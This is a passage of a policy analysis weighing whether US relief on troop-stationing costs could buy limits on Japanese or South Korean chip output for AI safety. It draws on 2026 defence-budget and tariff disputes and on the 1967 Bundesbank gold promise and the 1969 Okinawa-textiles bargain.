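It is unclear how many shelters Tokyo's offer would pay for. Raising the payment from 1.06 trillion to 1.5 trillion yen would add about 445 billion yen ($2.8 billion) over five years. If the weak yen and higher prices use up most of this, as the Jiji sources imply, very little would be left for construction. Either Japan plans a small programme, or officials are citing the same increase both to cover higher costs and to fund shelters.

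The Communist Party argues in *主張/米軍「思いやり」増額/地位協定違反の負担廃止こそ* (2026), an editorial in its newspaper Akahata, that the payments violate the SOFA and that Japan should abolish them. Its legal argument is stronger for wages and electricity, which the SOFA leaves Washington to pay, than for buildings on the bases, because the SOFA obliges Japan to provide facilities. The Communists have little influence over the government's dispute with Washington, which is about the size of the increase.

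### The quarrel over the defence budget

Japan is also deciding how much to spend on its own forces from fiscal 2027 to 2031, as part of a revision of its three main security documents due later in December. The Finance Ministry has proposed between 50 trillion and just under 60 trillion yen. Taro Honda, who heads the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's defence division, wants about 70 trillion and has suggested paying for it with tax rises or bonds, according to *LDP Official Sees Next Week as Crucial for Defense Spending Talks* (2026). He hoped for some agreement by 11 December, before Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi leaves for the G20 summit in the United States.

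Washington wants Japan to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on defence. Honda writes that this would require nearly 70 trillion yen over five years, but that seems far too low. Japan's GDP is more than 600 trillion yen a year, so 3.5 per cent over five years would be more than 100 trillion. Honda's figure would average a little over 2 per cent, unless the government counts other spending towards the target. Even if the party wins its argument with the Finance Ministry, the Americans will probably be dissatisfied.

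In the summer, American officials expected Japan to argue that its growing defence budget was a reason to keep the troop payment down, Jiji Press reported. If the Finance Ministry succeeds in capping that budget, the argument gets weaker, and Japan could end up paying more for US troops.

On 5 December the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a defence forum in California that "We expect Tokyo to pull its weight", adding that this meant spending more, according to *U.S. Expects Japan to Spend More on Defense* (2026). He had been due to meet the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, in Tokyo three days later, but the visit was postponed. Jiji linked the postponement partly to an American budget deadline on 11 December, so it is weak evidence of a breakdown in the talks. As of 6 December the two governments had not announced a deal on host-nation support, though both wanted one by the end of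 the year.

Honda and the Finance Ministry are at least 10 trillion yen apart on the defence budget, more than six times the gap between Washington and Tokyo over troop costs. If Washington accepted Japan's figure for the troops but then got Japan to raise its defence budget by a few trillion yen, the Japanese treasury would be worse off. But many politicians in the ruling coalition want the bigger budget anyway, so they might not see this as a cost.

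### Why waiting is harder this time

Trump stays in office until January 2029. If Japan waited for his successor again, it would have to go almost 22 months without an SMA or rely on short extensions. In 2021 it was never without one.

Japan could legally let the agreement lapse, and the default rule would then leave Washington to pay most of the $1.3 billion a year. Washington therefore also has a strong reason to settle, which is the main weakness in the view that delay hurts only Tokyo.

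But a lapse could be painful for Japan. Under the 2016 agreement, Japan paid for more than twice as many base workers as USFK threatened with unpaid leave in 2020. Many of the Japanese workers live in Okinawa, where the bases are already unpopular. Trump could also respond with tariffs, and Da mentions new increases that were looming in December.

Another one-year extension would avoid the lapse, but Japan would then face the same president a year later, after he had seen that it could not settle. Japan's budget cycle also favors settling now. The cabinet normally approves its draft budget in late December, and parliament has to approve a new SMA before April, so both governments want a figure this month.

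All this makes a compromise above 1.5 trillion yen more likely than it was in 2020, though Japan will not necessarily pay anything close to 3 trillion. Japanese officials surely remember how far Washington's demand on South Korea fell in 2020.

### Would relief be easier to offer in Tokyo than in Seoul?

Japan has more to gain than South Korea in one respect, because South Korea has already signed an agreement on its payments and Japan has none from April 2027. If Washington accepted 1.5 trillion yen, Tokyo would get a five-year agreement on terms it wants, lasting until March 2032, more than three years after Trump leaves office.

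The gain depends on what Japan would have paid otherwise. If the two sides would have settled at 2 trillion yen, a deal at 1.5 trillion would save Japan 100 billion yen a year, or about $630 million. If they would have settled at 1.6 trillion, it would save only about $125 million a year. Washington would be tempted to count from its opening demand and claim that it was giving up $1.9 billion a year, but Tokyo would have no reason to accept that figure.

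Trading relief for chip limits also gives the United States a reason to keep its demand high. Japanese officials could reasonably suspect that the Americans had asked for 3 trillion so that they could drop the demand in exchange for a concession. Japan would then be giving up chip sales to remove a threat, and could expect another when the agreement next ran out.

Japan's 2022 agreement fixes no total, which would make the trade easier. If the next agreement follows the same model, the two governments could settle on a basic payment now and a lower one for each year in which a chip output limit was in force, without rewriting the treaty. The same flexibility would also make the payment easy to raise, so Tokyo would want the lower figure in the agreement itself.

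The main obstacle is that negotiators want to settle the payment within weeks, while governments have not begun to negotiate a limit on chip output. If the negotiators sign an ordinary five-year deal, Washington will have used up its most valuable offer to Japan before the chip talks start. Tokyo could then answer, as Seoul does, that it already has an agreement. A one-year extension would keep the offer available, but Japan would have to accept another year of uncertainty for a chip deal it may not want.

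## US pressure on South Korean chip capacity in 2026

South Korea has already settled its troop payment until the end of 2030, and its sharpest dispute with Washington in late 2026 is about chips. Under Section 232, a trade law that allows tariffs on national security grounds, the United States has threatened chipmakers that do not build factories in America. Under Section 301, a trade law that covers unfair foreign practices, it has found that South Korea is building too much capacity at home. This is the closest any American demand has come to limiting how many chips South Korea may make, although Washington's reasons have nothing to do with AI safety.

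### Build in America or pay a tariff

In January 2026 the Trump administration put a 25 per cent Section 232 tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI processors. It exempted chips for American data centres, so the direct cost to South Korean memory makers was small. But the administration said broader chip tariffs could follow. The same month the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told memory makers they could build in America or pay a 100 per cent tariff.

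Lutnick sounded milder in early September, when he spoke of a "targeted" and "thoughtful" tariff policy for chips. South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said the Americans had given no date for new tariffs and that he expected them to keep their promise not to treat South Korean chips worse than competitors', according to The Korea Times' *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged* (2026). But Lutnick still said that companies that do not build in the United States should "expect to pay to enter the greatest market in the world", according to The Next Web's *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows*.

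Trump went further in early December, after a groundbreaking ceremony in Arizona for an expansion by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. He warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300 per cent, depending on the industry. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026) describes the warning as renewed pressure on both South Korean memory makers.

Samsung and SK Hynix would need to invest about six and a half times more in the United States to match TSMC, according to an analysis from Seoul that The Next Web cites. That would be very expensive, because memory factories depend on large-scale production in one place. The two companies also sell more than 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, so firms building AI data centres in the United States have few other places to buy memory and would probably pay much of any tariff. A 300 per cent tariff on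 memory is therefore hard to believe, though a much smaller one is plausible.

### Chips come back into the wider talks

Seoul kept chips out of its investment fund in November 2025, but in September 2026 a South Korean presidential official confirmed that chip investment had become part of the broader talks with Washington. The official also said that talks on nuclear-powered submarines had stalled, and that the various issues between the two countries were "sometimes affecting each other".

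The Next Web infers from this remark that Seoul could trade a concession on chips for something on defence, but that reads too much into it. A dispute over one subject can hinder talks on another without either government offering an exchange, and neither government had published a figure for new chip investment. Still, the remark is unusually direct evidence that chips and a security matter have become connected, as any trade of troop costs for chip limits would require.

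The remark offers limited support for the idea of trading relief on troop costs for limits on chip output. The security issue was submarines, not troop payments, and in return Washington wanted more chip factories in the United States.

### The overcapacity finding

The Section 301 case began as a way to replace Trump's country-by-country "reciprocal" tariffs, which the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026. In March the administration opened two new investigations, one into forced labour and the other into "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing. Seoul rejected both allegations in April, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul refutes excess capacity, forced labor allegations in letters to USTR* (2026), and consultations in May did not satisfy the Americans. In July the forced labour investigation led to a tariff of up to 12.5 per cent on South Korean goods, according to The Korea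 Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026).

On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs the investigations, determined that the policies of 14 economies, including South Korea, Japan, China and the European Union, were unreasonable and burdened American commerce (USTR, 2026). This finding is the legal condition for imposing tariffs under Section 301.

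USTR proposed a total tariff of 15 per cent on South Korean goods, the ceiling in the 2025 trade deal, so goods that already pay 12.5 per cent would pay at most 2.5 points more. But the rate could rise to 25 per cent if consultations fail or Washington decides that Seoul has not kept its commitments. Japan, Taiwan and the European Union have the same 15 per cent ceiling, and 이 (2026), in *美, 한국 제조업 제품에 ‘과잉생산 관세’ 15% 제안*, notes that the possible 25 per cent is higher than the rate for Japan or the EU. USTR will take written comments until 5 January 2027 and start hearings on 25 January.

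USTR's argument about chips starts from market share. Besides their DRAM sales, the two South Korean companies hold 51 per cent of the market for NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. USTR attributes this partly to the government's tax credits for research and factories, faster permits, and help with power and water. According to 이 (2026), in *美는 왜 한국 자동차·반도체·석유화학을 지목했나*, USTR also predicts that the factories South Korea is adding to meet AI demand could leave the world with too much memory.

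USTR's 194-page report on South Korea also cites some forecasters' expectation that memory prices will peak in 2027 and the expansion of state-backed Chinese memory makers, according to Faisal's *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout* (2026). USTR also pointed to Seoul's target of $200 billion in chip exports by 2030, according to *美, '과잉생산' 원인으로 韓 반도체·車 육성 정책 지목* (2026), from the South Korean news site iNews24.

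The case on chips is weaker than the one USTR makes about petrochemicals, where some South Korean plants run at only 60-odd per cent of capacity. Idle plants are good evidence of overcapacity, but a large market share is not, because a company can dominate a market that is short of its product. USTR's treatment of cars is odder, because it counted emergency loans as evidence of overproduction when Seoul had offered them in 2025 to help carmakers cope with American tariffs. 김 (2026) points out in *한국 반도체 지적하다 돌연 ‘태국’ 등장* that the report on South Korea calls the country Thailand at one point.

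### The south-western cluster

USTR's main example is a group of chip plants planned for Gwangju and the surrounding Honam region in the south-west. Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won towards a total of four plants there, according to *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (Yi, 2026). The pledges total about $600 billion, more than 500 times what Seoul pays towards US troops this year.

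The government plans to contribute far less, spending 6 trillion won on the cluster over four years, according to iNews24's *美, 호남 반도체 클러스터 지목* (2026). That is 1.5 trillion won a year, almost exactly the troop payment. If Washington waived the whole payment, Seoul would save enough to cover its direct support for this cluster, but the saving would be tiny compared with what the companies intend to invest.

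The US Air Force also uses the Gwangju air base that is to make way for the cluster, so Washington presumably has some say over when its forces leave. If so, it could delay part of the project without imposing a tariff, though nobody has reported that it plans to.

The cluster is also hard for President Lee Jae-myung to give up because it would create a second big chipmaking centre outside the Seoul area, in a region that has long been his party's stronghold. The Next Web reports that SK Hynix is separately spending $720 billion on memory plants at Yongin, south of Seoul, so a very large expansion would continue even if the south-western cluster were cancelled.

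### What Washington wants Seoul to change

The proposed tariff would apparently not apply to chips. *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026) reports that USTR's notice exempts goods under Section 232 and names semiconductors among them. The Section 232 tariff of January covered only some processors, so memory makers will want to see the final wording, but the South Korean press generally treats chips as exempt. Cars are exempt too. Makers of plastics and battery materials could still face the tariff, although the dispute is largely about memory.

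For every $10 billion of South Korean exports, raising the US tariff from 15 to 25 per cent would add $1 billion a year in duties, nearly as much as South Korea pays toward the cost of US troops. American importers would bear some of that, but Seoul would still have a much stronger reason to avoid the higher tariff than to seek a discount on troop costs.

Washington does not appear to have named a level of output, a number of plants or a subsidy that it would accept, so it is less clear what Seoul would have to do. Washington wants consultations to ease its concerns about oversupply, and Seoul could try to ease them by cutting support, building more slowly or investing more in the United States. Seoul would have no assurance that cancelling one plant was enough.

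Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told CNBC that the South Korean plans were "not responding to actual demand". But Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University, thinks Washington mostly wants more chip plants in the United States. *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that he recommends South Korea go ahead with its factories at home and be flexible about adding production lines in the United States.

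The professor's reading fits the evidence better than Greer's. If the world had too much chip capacity, pressing Samsung and SK Hynix to build more plants in America would make the problem worse. Washington's two demands are consistent only if it cares mainly about where the plants are.

An agreement on chips might not end the pressure either. Two days before the finding, 22 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Greer to complain about South Korean plans to regulate online platforms and delivery fees. Heo Jun-young, an economist at Sogang University, told iNews24 that a tariff over digital rules could come next.

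### "Too little production"

Lee responded on 29 November, after a hike with reporters, by asking whether the real problem wasn't that "there's currently too little production, and semiconductor prices are soaring". He suggested that the Americans knew this, and added, "Don't you need a justification to pursue a policy?" Faisal quotes both remarks. Lee also defended the state's role in general, arguing that industrial competition is now between countries as well as companies.

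His ministry made a similar case with less sarcasm, saying that companies base their investment on demand while the government concentrates on infrastructure. It does not plan major changes to its industrial policy. Officials and companies met on 1 December to prepare a joint response, according to The Korea Herald's *Govt, industry discuss US tariffs targeting excess capacity* (2026).

Lee is right about today's market, but his reply does not refute the forecast. New memory plants take years to build, so the south-western ones will sell into the market of the 2030s. Memory booms have also often ended in gluts. Prices collapsed as recently as 2023, and both South Korean companies made heavy losses on chips. USTR could be right about a future glut but wrong to blame state support, because the present shortage gives every memory maker a reason to expand.

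*트럼프식 내로남불* (홍, 2026) reports the criticism that Washington is applying a double standard, since it has given its own chip industry huge grants and tax breaks. An unnamed South Korean industry source made the same point to iNews24, citing aid to chip plants in Texas and Arizona. American firms' much smaller share of the memory market, which USTR could cite in reply, would not make American subsidies any more market-driven than South Korean ones.

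### Samsung and SK Hynix between two governments

The companies have mostly tried to keep both governments content. A second industry source told iNews24 that the plans for the south-western cluster had not changed. The first source said that memory chips were in short supply and that chipmakers needed to expand. That source also thought an extra tariff on chips was unlikely, because big American technology companies would have to pay more for them.

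SK Hynix is also building in the United States. In August it broke ground on a $4 billion plant in Indiana that will package HBM, a type of memory used for AI, with mass production due in the second half of 2029. The plant will assemble finished DRAM chips, so SK Hynix will still have to make the DRAM elsewhere.

SK Hynix's larger American plan has collapsed. Its subsidiary Solidigm had intended to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York state, financed partly by sales from its factory in Dalian, China. Solidigm dropped the plan after Washington failed to grant licences for new American equipment at Dalian. One part of the US government was therefore pressing the company to build in America while another was withholding licences it needed to help fund the plants. An industry official told Lee Min-hyung that the South Korean chipmakers "look to be squeezed".

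The episode suggests that an output limit would be hard to negotiate with these companies. They already have to satisfy US tariff policy, US export controls and a South Korean president who wants more factories at home. A limit would conflict with the president's goal, and possibly with the promises the companies make to avoid tariffs.

### Moving factories is different from making fewer chips

Washington is trying to change where companies make chips and who makes money from them. A limit for AI safety would be about the total number, wherever the factories stood. The likely effects are quite different:

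| | South Korean output | US output | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232 threats to make chipmakers build in America | Same or lower | Higher | Same or higher |
| Section 301 pressure on South Korean expansion | Lower than planned | Same or higher | Lower at first, then others make up much of the loss |
| International limit for AI safety | Lower than planned | Lower than planned | Lower than planned |

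The Section 301 pressure could still matter for a while, because other DRAM makers could not quickly replace lost South Korean output. If the two South Korean companies made 70 of every 100 units of DRAM and cut their output by a tenth, everyone else would have to expand by almost a quarter, from 30 units to 37, to fill the gap. They could not do that in a few months, but high prices would encourage them to do it over several years. Micron would gain, and so would the Chinese firms that USTR says it is worried about.

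US pressure could even increase the supply of AI chips. If Samsung and SK Hynix build as planned in South Korea and also build in the United States to avoid tariffs, there will be more memory plants than either government's policy alone would have produced.

### Easier to negotiate, or easier to dismiss?

The pressure could help a proposal for a limit. Seoul used to treat its chip capacity as a domestic matter, but now it has to discuss factory plans with a foreign government. Washington can also promise to keep the tariff at 15 per cent. That promise could easily be worth more to South Korea than any plausible relief on troop costs, so a negotiator could offer the two together.

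A limit that also bound American plants might even suit Seoul better than the present demands, which leave Micron free to expand.

But the pressure has probably done more harm than good. Lee has told the public that the Americans are looking for a pretext. If Washington came back in 2027 with a safety argument for building fewer plants in Gwangju, South Koreans would reasonably suspect it was the same demand with a better excuse. Lee's government has also said it will not change course, so accepting a limit soon afterwards would look like giving in to a tariff threat.

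The damage may spread beyond South Korea. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings*, argues that the proposed tariffs will hurt American efforts to deal with global excess capacity. They would probably also hurt efforts to limit chip output, which would need the cooperation of many of the same countries. USTR's list includes South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the European Union, to which the Netherlands belongs.

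Lee's reply does not undercut the argument for a safety limit. He answers the charge of overcapacity well by pointing to strong demand. But people who want to slow AI development worry because demand is so strong, and a limit would deliberately leave some of it unmet. Seoul would need a different objection, such as doubting the danger or refusing to bear so much of the cost.

That difference would be hard to explain while the United States was celebrating new chip plants in Arizona. Washington could best show good faith by including a limit on American factories in the first draft, to take effect on the same day as South Korea's. It would also have to rule out using the 25 per cent tariff to address overcapacity. Otherwise, Seoul could accept the safety limit and still face a demand to cancel plants that the limit allowed.

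## Two Cold War bargains that tied US forces to economic restraint

Washington has used its military position at least twice to get an ally to accept economic limits. In 1967, while Washington was considering bringing troops home, the head of West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, promised not to exchange dollars for American gold. West Germany kept that promise for more than four years. In 1969 Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, secretly promised President Richard Nixon that Japan would limit its textile exports. Nixon in turn agreed to give back Okinawa, which the United States had governed since 1945. Within months, Sato had failed to keep his promise.

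| | West Germany, 1967 | Japan, 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint promised | No conversion of dollars into gold | A ceiling on exports of woollen and synthetic textiles |
| What Washington offered | A threat eased: most of the troops stayed | A benefit: the return of Okinawa |
| Who had to hold back | The central bank | Private manufacturers |
| Who paid at home | Nobody directly, though the Bundesbank held a weakening currency | Textile firms, and later taxpayers |
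| Publicity | Public by 1971 at the latest | Secret when the leaders agreed it |

### How troops in Germany put American gold at risk

After the Second World War, the United States promised foreign central banks that it would exchange their dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. American forces in West Germany spent large sums locally, and many of those dollars ended up at the Bundesbank, which could then exchange them for gold. From the late 1950s, Americans feared that European countries would demand gold on a large scale, according to the Bundesbank's own account, *The Blessing letter*.

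The offset agreements, which began in 1961, were meant to bring back the dollars that US forces spent in West Germany. West Germany bought American weapons worth roughly the same amount. This differed from host-nation support because Washington still paid for its troops and West Germany got weapons for its money. The agreement for the two years to mid-1967 called for West Germany to buy about $1.35 billion of weapons.

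The weapons purchases helped the United States less than the totals suggest. In 1969, Bergsten wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that West Germany would have made the early purchases anyway (*Memorandum From C. Fred Bergsten of the National Security Council Staff*). South Korea's 2025 promise to buy $25 billion of American arms has the same weakness. Later the Germans bought US Treasury bonds, which critics said only postponed the problem, since Washington would have to repay them. American officials also tried to get West Germany to pay perhaps $400 million a year of the forces' own costs. This would have helped more, but the Germans thought it politically indefensible because it was too much like paying for an occupation.

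### The crisis of 1966 and the Bundesbank's letter

By 1966 West Germany was short of money and behind on its arms purchases. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard went to Washington that September to ask for easier terms, and President Lyndon Johnson refused. Erhard's coalition collapsed a month later in a quarrel over the budget, which the arms bill had made harder to balance. Senator Mike Mansfield was pressing for large troop cuts in Europe to reduce the outflow of dollars. Versions of his proposal kept coming back under Nixon, according to the *Volume Summary* from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

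The United States, Britain and West Germany then held joint talks on troops and money. Zimmermann (2002), in *Money and Security*, writes that both NATO's survival and the dollar's link to gold were at stake. When the American negotiator, John McCloy, telephoned the Bundesbank's president, Karl Blessing, Blessing told him that the Americans had a balance of payments problem "and nothing more". Blessing added that his bank was already being reasonable by not converting its dollars into gold, and he later recalled offering to put this in writing for a limited period.

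On 30 March 1967, Blessing wrote to the chairman of the US Federal Reserve that the Bundesbank had refrained from converting dollars in order to support monetary cooperation and avoid disturbing the markets. He said it would continue this policy and gave no end date.

The Bundesbank also agreed to buy $500 million of American government bonds, and Washington stopped insisting that West Germany offset the full cost of the troops by buying weapons. But about 35,000 American and 6,000 British soldiers were still to leave West Germany, according to a conference report from IAI (1967), an Italian foreign policy institute. The United States had roughly a quarter of a million soldiers there, and the departing American units remained assigned to NATO, so the threat of withdrawal was much smaller but still present.

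### A promise that cost little until it ended

Bergsten called the gold promise "by far the most important part" of the package. It did not improve the official balance of payments figures, but it let the United States run deficits without losing gold to one of its largest creditors. He saw no sign that the Germans were seriously unhappy about it. The promise required no payment from the German treasury and took no sales from German companies.

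Nixon made the promise irrelevant on 15 August 1971, when he stopped exchanging dollars for gold without West Germany's consent. The Bundesbank had held on to its dollars to protect that system, and they soon lost value against both gold and the mark. Gold passed $100 an ounce in 1973, so gold bought for $1 billion at $35 an ounce would have been worth nearly $2.9 billion by then. West Germany could never have made that profit on all its dollars, because a very large conversion would probably have led the United States to stop selling gold much sooner.

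By then, Blessing regretted the letter. In an interview that Der Spiegel published in May 1971, he said he felt personally to blame and that the bank should simply have converted its dollars. He had given in partly because he feared the foreign policy consequences of an American withdrawal.

The offset agreements lasted longer than the gold promise. Nixon's administration signed one in July 1969 and another in December 1971. The two countries stopped making them in 1976, after exchange rates had begun to float and the original problem had changed.

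### How explicit was the German link?

According to Bergsten, the Johnson administration had tied American troop levels "explicitly" to full offset by West Germany. Blessing, a central banker, recalled that nobody had put the threat into words, though it was always in the background. Both may be right, because American officials could make open demands about arms purchases while leaving Blessing to work out what would happen if he asked for gold.

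Historians also disagree about how much Blessing gave up. Zimmermann argues that the Bundesbank surrendered an important part of its monetary independence. Schmidt (2003), in *Die deutsche Position im "International Monetary System" 1958-1968*, reads the letter as describing what the bank was already doing and meant to continue. In a passage that the Bundesbank quotes, she points out that the bank refused both before and after the letter to use gold purchases to force Washington into a better payments policy, because upsetting the monetary system was not in West Germany's interest.

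Schmidt is probably right that the letter changed little in 1967. If so, the United States was promised something it would mostly have had anyway, which helps explain why the promise lasted. But a written promise is harder to drop than a habit, and this one mattered more as German dollar holdings grew. Blessing's regret suggests that he felt bound by it.

### A proposal to give up payments for monetary cooperation

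Bergsten's memorandum also describes the closest historical parallel to trading relief on troop costs for chip limits. The United States was spending close to $1 billion a year on its military in West Germany, which was offering to offset about three quarters of that. The offer included $350 million of weapons purchases, about $70 million of other purchases and about $300 million of loans, but the Treasury wanted more.

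Bergsten suggested accepting the German offer for one year and then dropping the demand for military offsets if West Germany cooperated on monetary policy. Washington would ask it to keep the gold promise, support a new international reserve asset, discuss more flexible exchange rates and raise the value of the mark after that year's election. He thought this would make the American commitment to defend the country more credible and would cost the German budget nothing. The risks were that Congress would demand troop cuts once the payments stopped, and that the Germans would not do enough on monetary policy.

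The State Department's historians found no record that the memorandum reached Nixon, and the administration signed an ordinary offset agreement that summer. West Germany raised the value of the mark by about 9 per cent in October anyway. If Washington had granted relief on troop costs in exchange, it would have been hard to tell whether the relief had made any difference. The same would be true of relief granted for a chip limit set above what manufacturers already planned to make.

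### Okinawa for textiles

Nixon promised in his 1968 campaign to limit imports of woollen and synthetic textiles, which helped him win votes in the southern states, where many of the mills were. Sato had made the return of Okinawa the main aim of his government. *The Precarious Linkage between Trade and Security* (Toyoda and Gabe, 2019) gives the fullest account of how the two issues became connected.

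American diplomats officially kept Okinawa and textiles separate. In August 1969 the ambassador in Tokyo, Armin Meyer, told the foreign minister that he had no intention of putting the two in one package, but that he could not deny a possible connection. By October he was warning of big trouble unless something happened on textiles.

Kissinger was meanwhile negotiating through Kei Wakaizumi, an academic whom Sato used as a secret envoy. Wakaizumi indicated that Sato would accept the export limits in return for an Okinawa without nuclear weapons, according to Schaller, in *The Nixon 'Shocks' And U.S.-Japan Strategic Relations, 1969-74*. The two men wrote a script for the leaders' meeting that November. These were its main terms, from the Office of the Historian's *Briefing Paper Prepared for President Nixon*:

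- Japan would limit exports of all textiles made of wool, man-made fibres and their blends for at least five years.
- The ceiling would be the level of imports in a twelve-month period ending no later than June 1969, plus yearly growth roughly in line with the American market.
- Negotiators would settle the details in Geneva by the end of 1969, and a wider agreement with other exporting countries would follow by the end of March 1970.
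- Neither government would publicly link the matter with Okinawa.

Sato was to hold himself "personally responsible" for the result. The Japanese side asked the Americans to demand more than this in Geneva, presumably so that Japan could appear to bargain them down.

The leaders met in Washington from 19 to 21 November and announced that Okinawa would return to Japan in 1972, but left textiles out of the communiqué. A British diplomat's letter, in the FCO's *Long-term policy on International trade in textiles* (1969), describes a Japanese official's relief at the omission. Sato feared that voters would think he had traded away the textile industry to get the islands back. He also signed a secret paper allowing the United States to bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency.

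Nixon gave up less than it seemed, because he sought concessions from Japan for something he already had good reason to do. His staff had concluded in March 1969 that Japanese pressure for the islands' return was unstoppable, and that the United States could lose its bases if it refused.

### Why Tokyo did not deliver

Toyoda and Gabe write that Sato did not tell the people who would have to carry out the promise, among them two successive trade ministers, Masayoshi Ohira and Kiichi Miyazawa, and the ambassador in Washington. He also made no effort to win over the industry. A month before the summit, the Daily News Record's *Let's Settle Our Quotas At GATT, Japan to Tell Us* had reported that Japan would accept limits only if an international conference found that its exports were harming American producers. Officials went on defending that position because they did not know Sato had abandoned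 it.

When the Americans presented the agreed terms in Geneva, the Japanese delegation rejected them. By then Sato was campaigning for a general election on his success over Okinawa, and admitting the textile deal could have hurt his campaign. His party and its allies won 303 of the 486 seats in the lower house in December.

Many Japanese textile firms were already in difficulty, and synthetic fibres were one of the few parts of the industry with good prospects. Limits on each type of product would also hurt companies that made only one type. Once Sato began calling for an early settlement, manufacturers suspected a secret bargain and became more stubborn. Ministers then had even less reason to defend a concession that nobody had explained to them.

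In March 1970 Sato told a diplomat in Washington to find a way of meeting Kissinger secretly to settle the dispute, according to declassified Japanese documents cited in The Japan Times' *Sato eyed secret talks to resolve U.S. textiles row* (2011). In June, talks between Miyazawa and the American commerce secretary failed. Sato saw Nixon again in October, complained that people at home suspected him of a secret deal, and promised to settle the matter before the American midterm elections, but he failed again.

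The industry eventually offered to limit itself, but it wanted to choose the terms. In March 1971 Japanese manufacturers announced a three-year plan they had worked out with Wilbur Mills, a powerful Democrat in the House of Representatives. American textile companies called it too weak, and Nixon rejected it, partly because Mills, a political rival, was getting the credit. Sato said the industry had acted without his approval, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Japan*.

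### What Nixon would not use as leverage

David Kennedy, whom Nixon had put in charge of the textile talks, proposed on 1 June 1971 that Washington delay signing the treaty returning Okinawa until Japan gave way. Kissinger rejected this as too extreme. Kennedy then suggested keeping the Senkaku Islands, a small group that Taiwan also claimed, under American control. He intended this to win Taiwan's agreement on textiles and shock Japan into making a deal.

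Nixon refused on 7 June, ten days before the signing. He was willing to press Japan as hard as necessary on trade, but thought it was too late to go back on the promise to return Okinawa. Returning the islands protected American base rights, and breaking the promise would have put those rights at risk. For the same reason, Sato did not lose Okinawa when he failed to deliver on textiles.

Kennedy also tried a concession on base costs. Japan wanted American patrol aircraft to leave Naha airport, on Okinawa, and had offered to pay for the move out of $65 million it had already promised for bases. The Pentagon wanted Japan to pay for it with additional money. Kennedy persuaded Washington to drop that demand, worth about $20 million, hoping that the finance minister, Takeo Fukuda, would compromise on textiles in return.

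Fukuda agreed to read the status of forces agreement loosely, so that Washington could spend the $65 million on repairs and even new buildings at bases throughout Japan. Seven years before its "sympathy budget" began, Japan was thus already loosening the default rule on who pays base costs. Toyoda and Gabe suggest that the timing looks like repayment for the aircraft decision, but they find that it did nothing to settle the textile dispute.

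The concession was tiny, so its failure proves little about a larger offer. But it does show that relief on troop costs can go to people who cannot deliver what Washington wants. Fukuda could decide how Japan spent its money for the bases, but the trade ministry was responsible for textiles.

### The deadline of October 1971

Nixon's speech of 15 August 1971 ended West Germany's gold promise and also brought the pressure that finally moved Japan. That day he put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports and declared a national emergency. The declaration appeared to let him use the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime law, to impose textile quotas without asking Congress. He decided the same day to impose them unless Japan agreed to a deal by 15 October, according to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1971).

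Kennedy told Japanese ministers on 9 September that the United States would probably act alone after the deadline. Nixon later confirmed the deadline at a press conference, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. He was more doubtful in private: the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records him saying on 8 October that using the act "would be very bad", but that the Americans had to keep the threat alive. He complained that Japan had got Okinawa while "All we got was a promise. Never again."

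Sato had meanwhile given the trade ministry to Kakuei Tanaka, who hoped to succeed him as prime minister and had good reason to settle the dispute. Tanaka publicly attacked the American demands while privately preparing an agreement. He put together about 200 billion yen (roughly $600 million) for the industry, much of it to buy surplus machines and provide cheap loans to firms that changed business. He also got the Americans to accept three years of limits instead of five. The two governments agreed on 15 October, the day of the deadline.

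Japan faced the threat of quotas as well as tariffs, and was already paying the surcharge. Japanese firms were likely to face limits whether they agreed or not, so a voluntary agreement was easier to accept. The compensation meant taxpayers shared the cost.

A week later Nixon assured Nobusuke Kishi, Sato's brother and a former prime minister, that he would push the Senate to approve the Okinawa treaty quickly. Nixon's aide added that Washington would be flexible about giving up some bases, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The Senate approved the treaty in November, and Japan took over the islands in May 1972.

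The limits had little effect. Japanese exports stayed below the ceiling because cheaper producers elsewhere in Asia were taking the market, and in 1974 the two governments shortened the list of products the limits covered.

### Was there really a bargain?

Toyoda and Gabe conclude that the exchange of Okinawa for textiles never took place. Their main evidence is from 1971, when Nixon and Kissinger refused to use the islands as leverage and the settlement followed economic threats instead. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its documents on Japan, however, says that the two governments "secretly linked" otherwise separate policies. It adds that such deals left officials unpersuaded. Kissinger noted that policies based on secret agreements "must seem pretty ridiculous" to the bureaucrats who had to support them.

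Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a bargain. The 1969 script is strong evidence that the leaders made one, because they would have had little reason to promise not to link the two subjects in public unless they had already done so in private. The Japanese documents also confirm Wakaizumi's account that Nixon gave Sato a top-secret page of export demands at the summit. But neither promise legally depended on the other, and Nixon never used Okinawa to enforce Sato's promise. The arrangement was a bargain when the leaders made it, but it had largely stopped working as one by the spring of 1970.

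Sato's exact words remain uncertain. Kissinger insisted that Sato had taken full responsibility and given a personal vow, while a member of Kissinger's staff remembered something closer to a promise to do his best. Sato may have left himself room to back out, but he repeated the promise in October 1970, so a misunderstanding cannot fully explain what followed.

### A central bank could deliver what an industry could not

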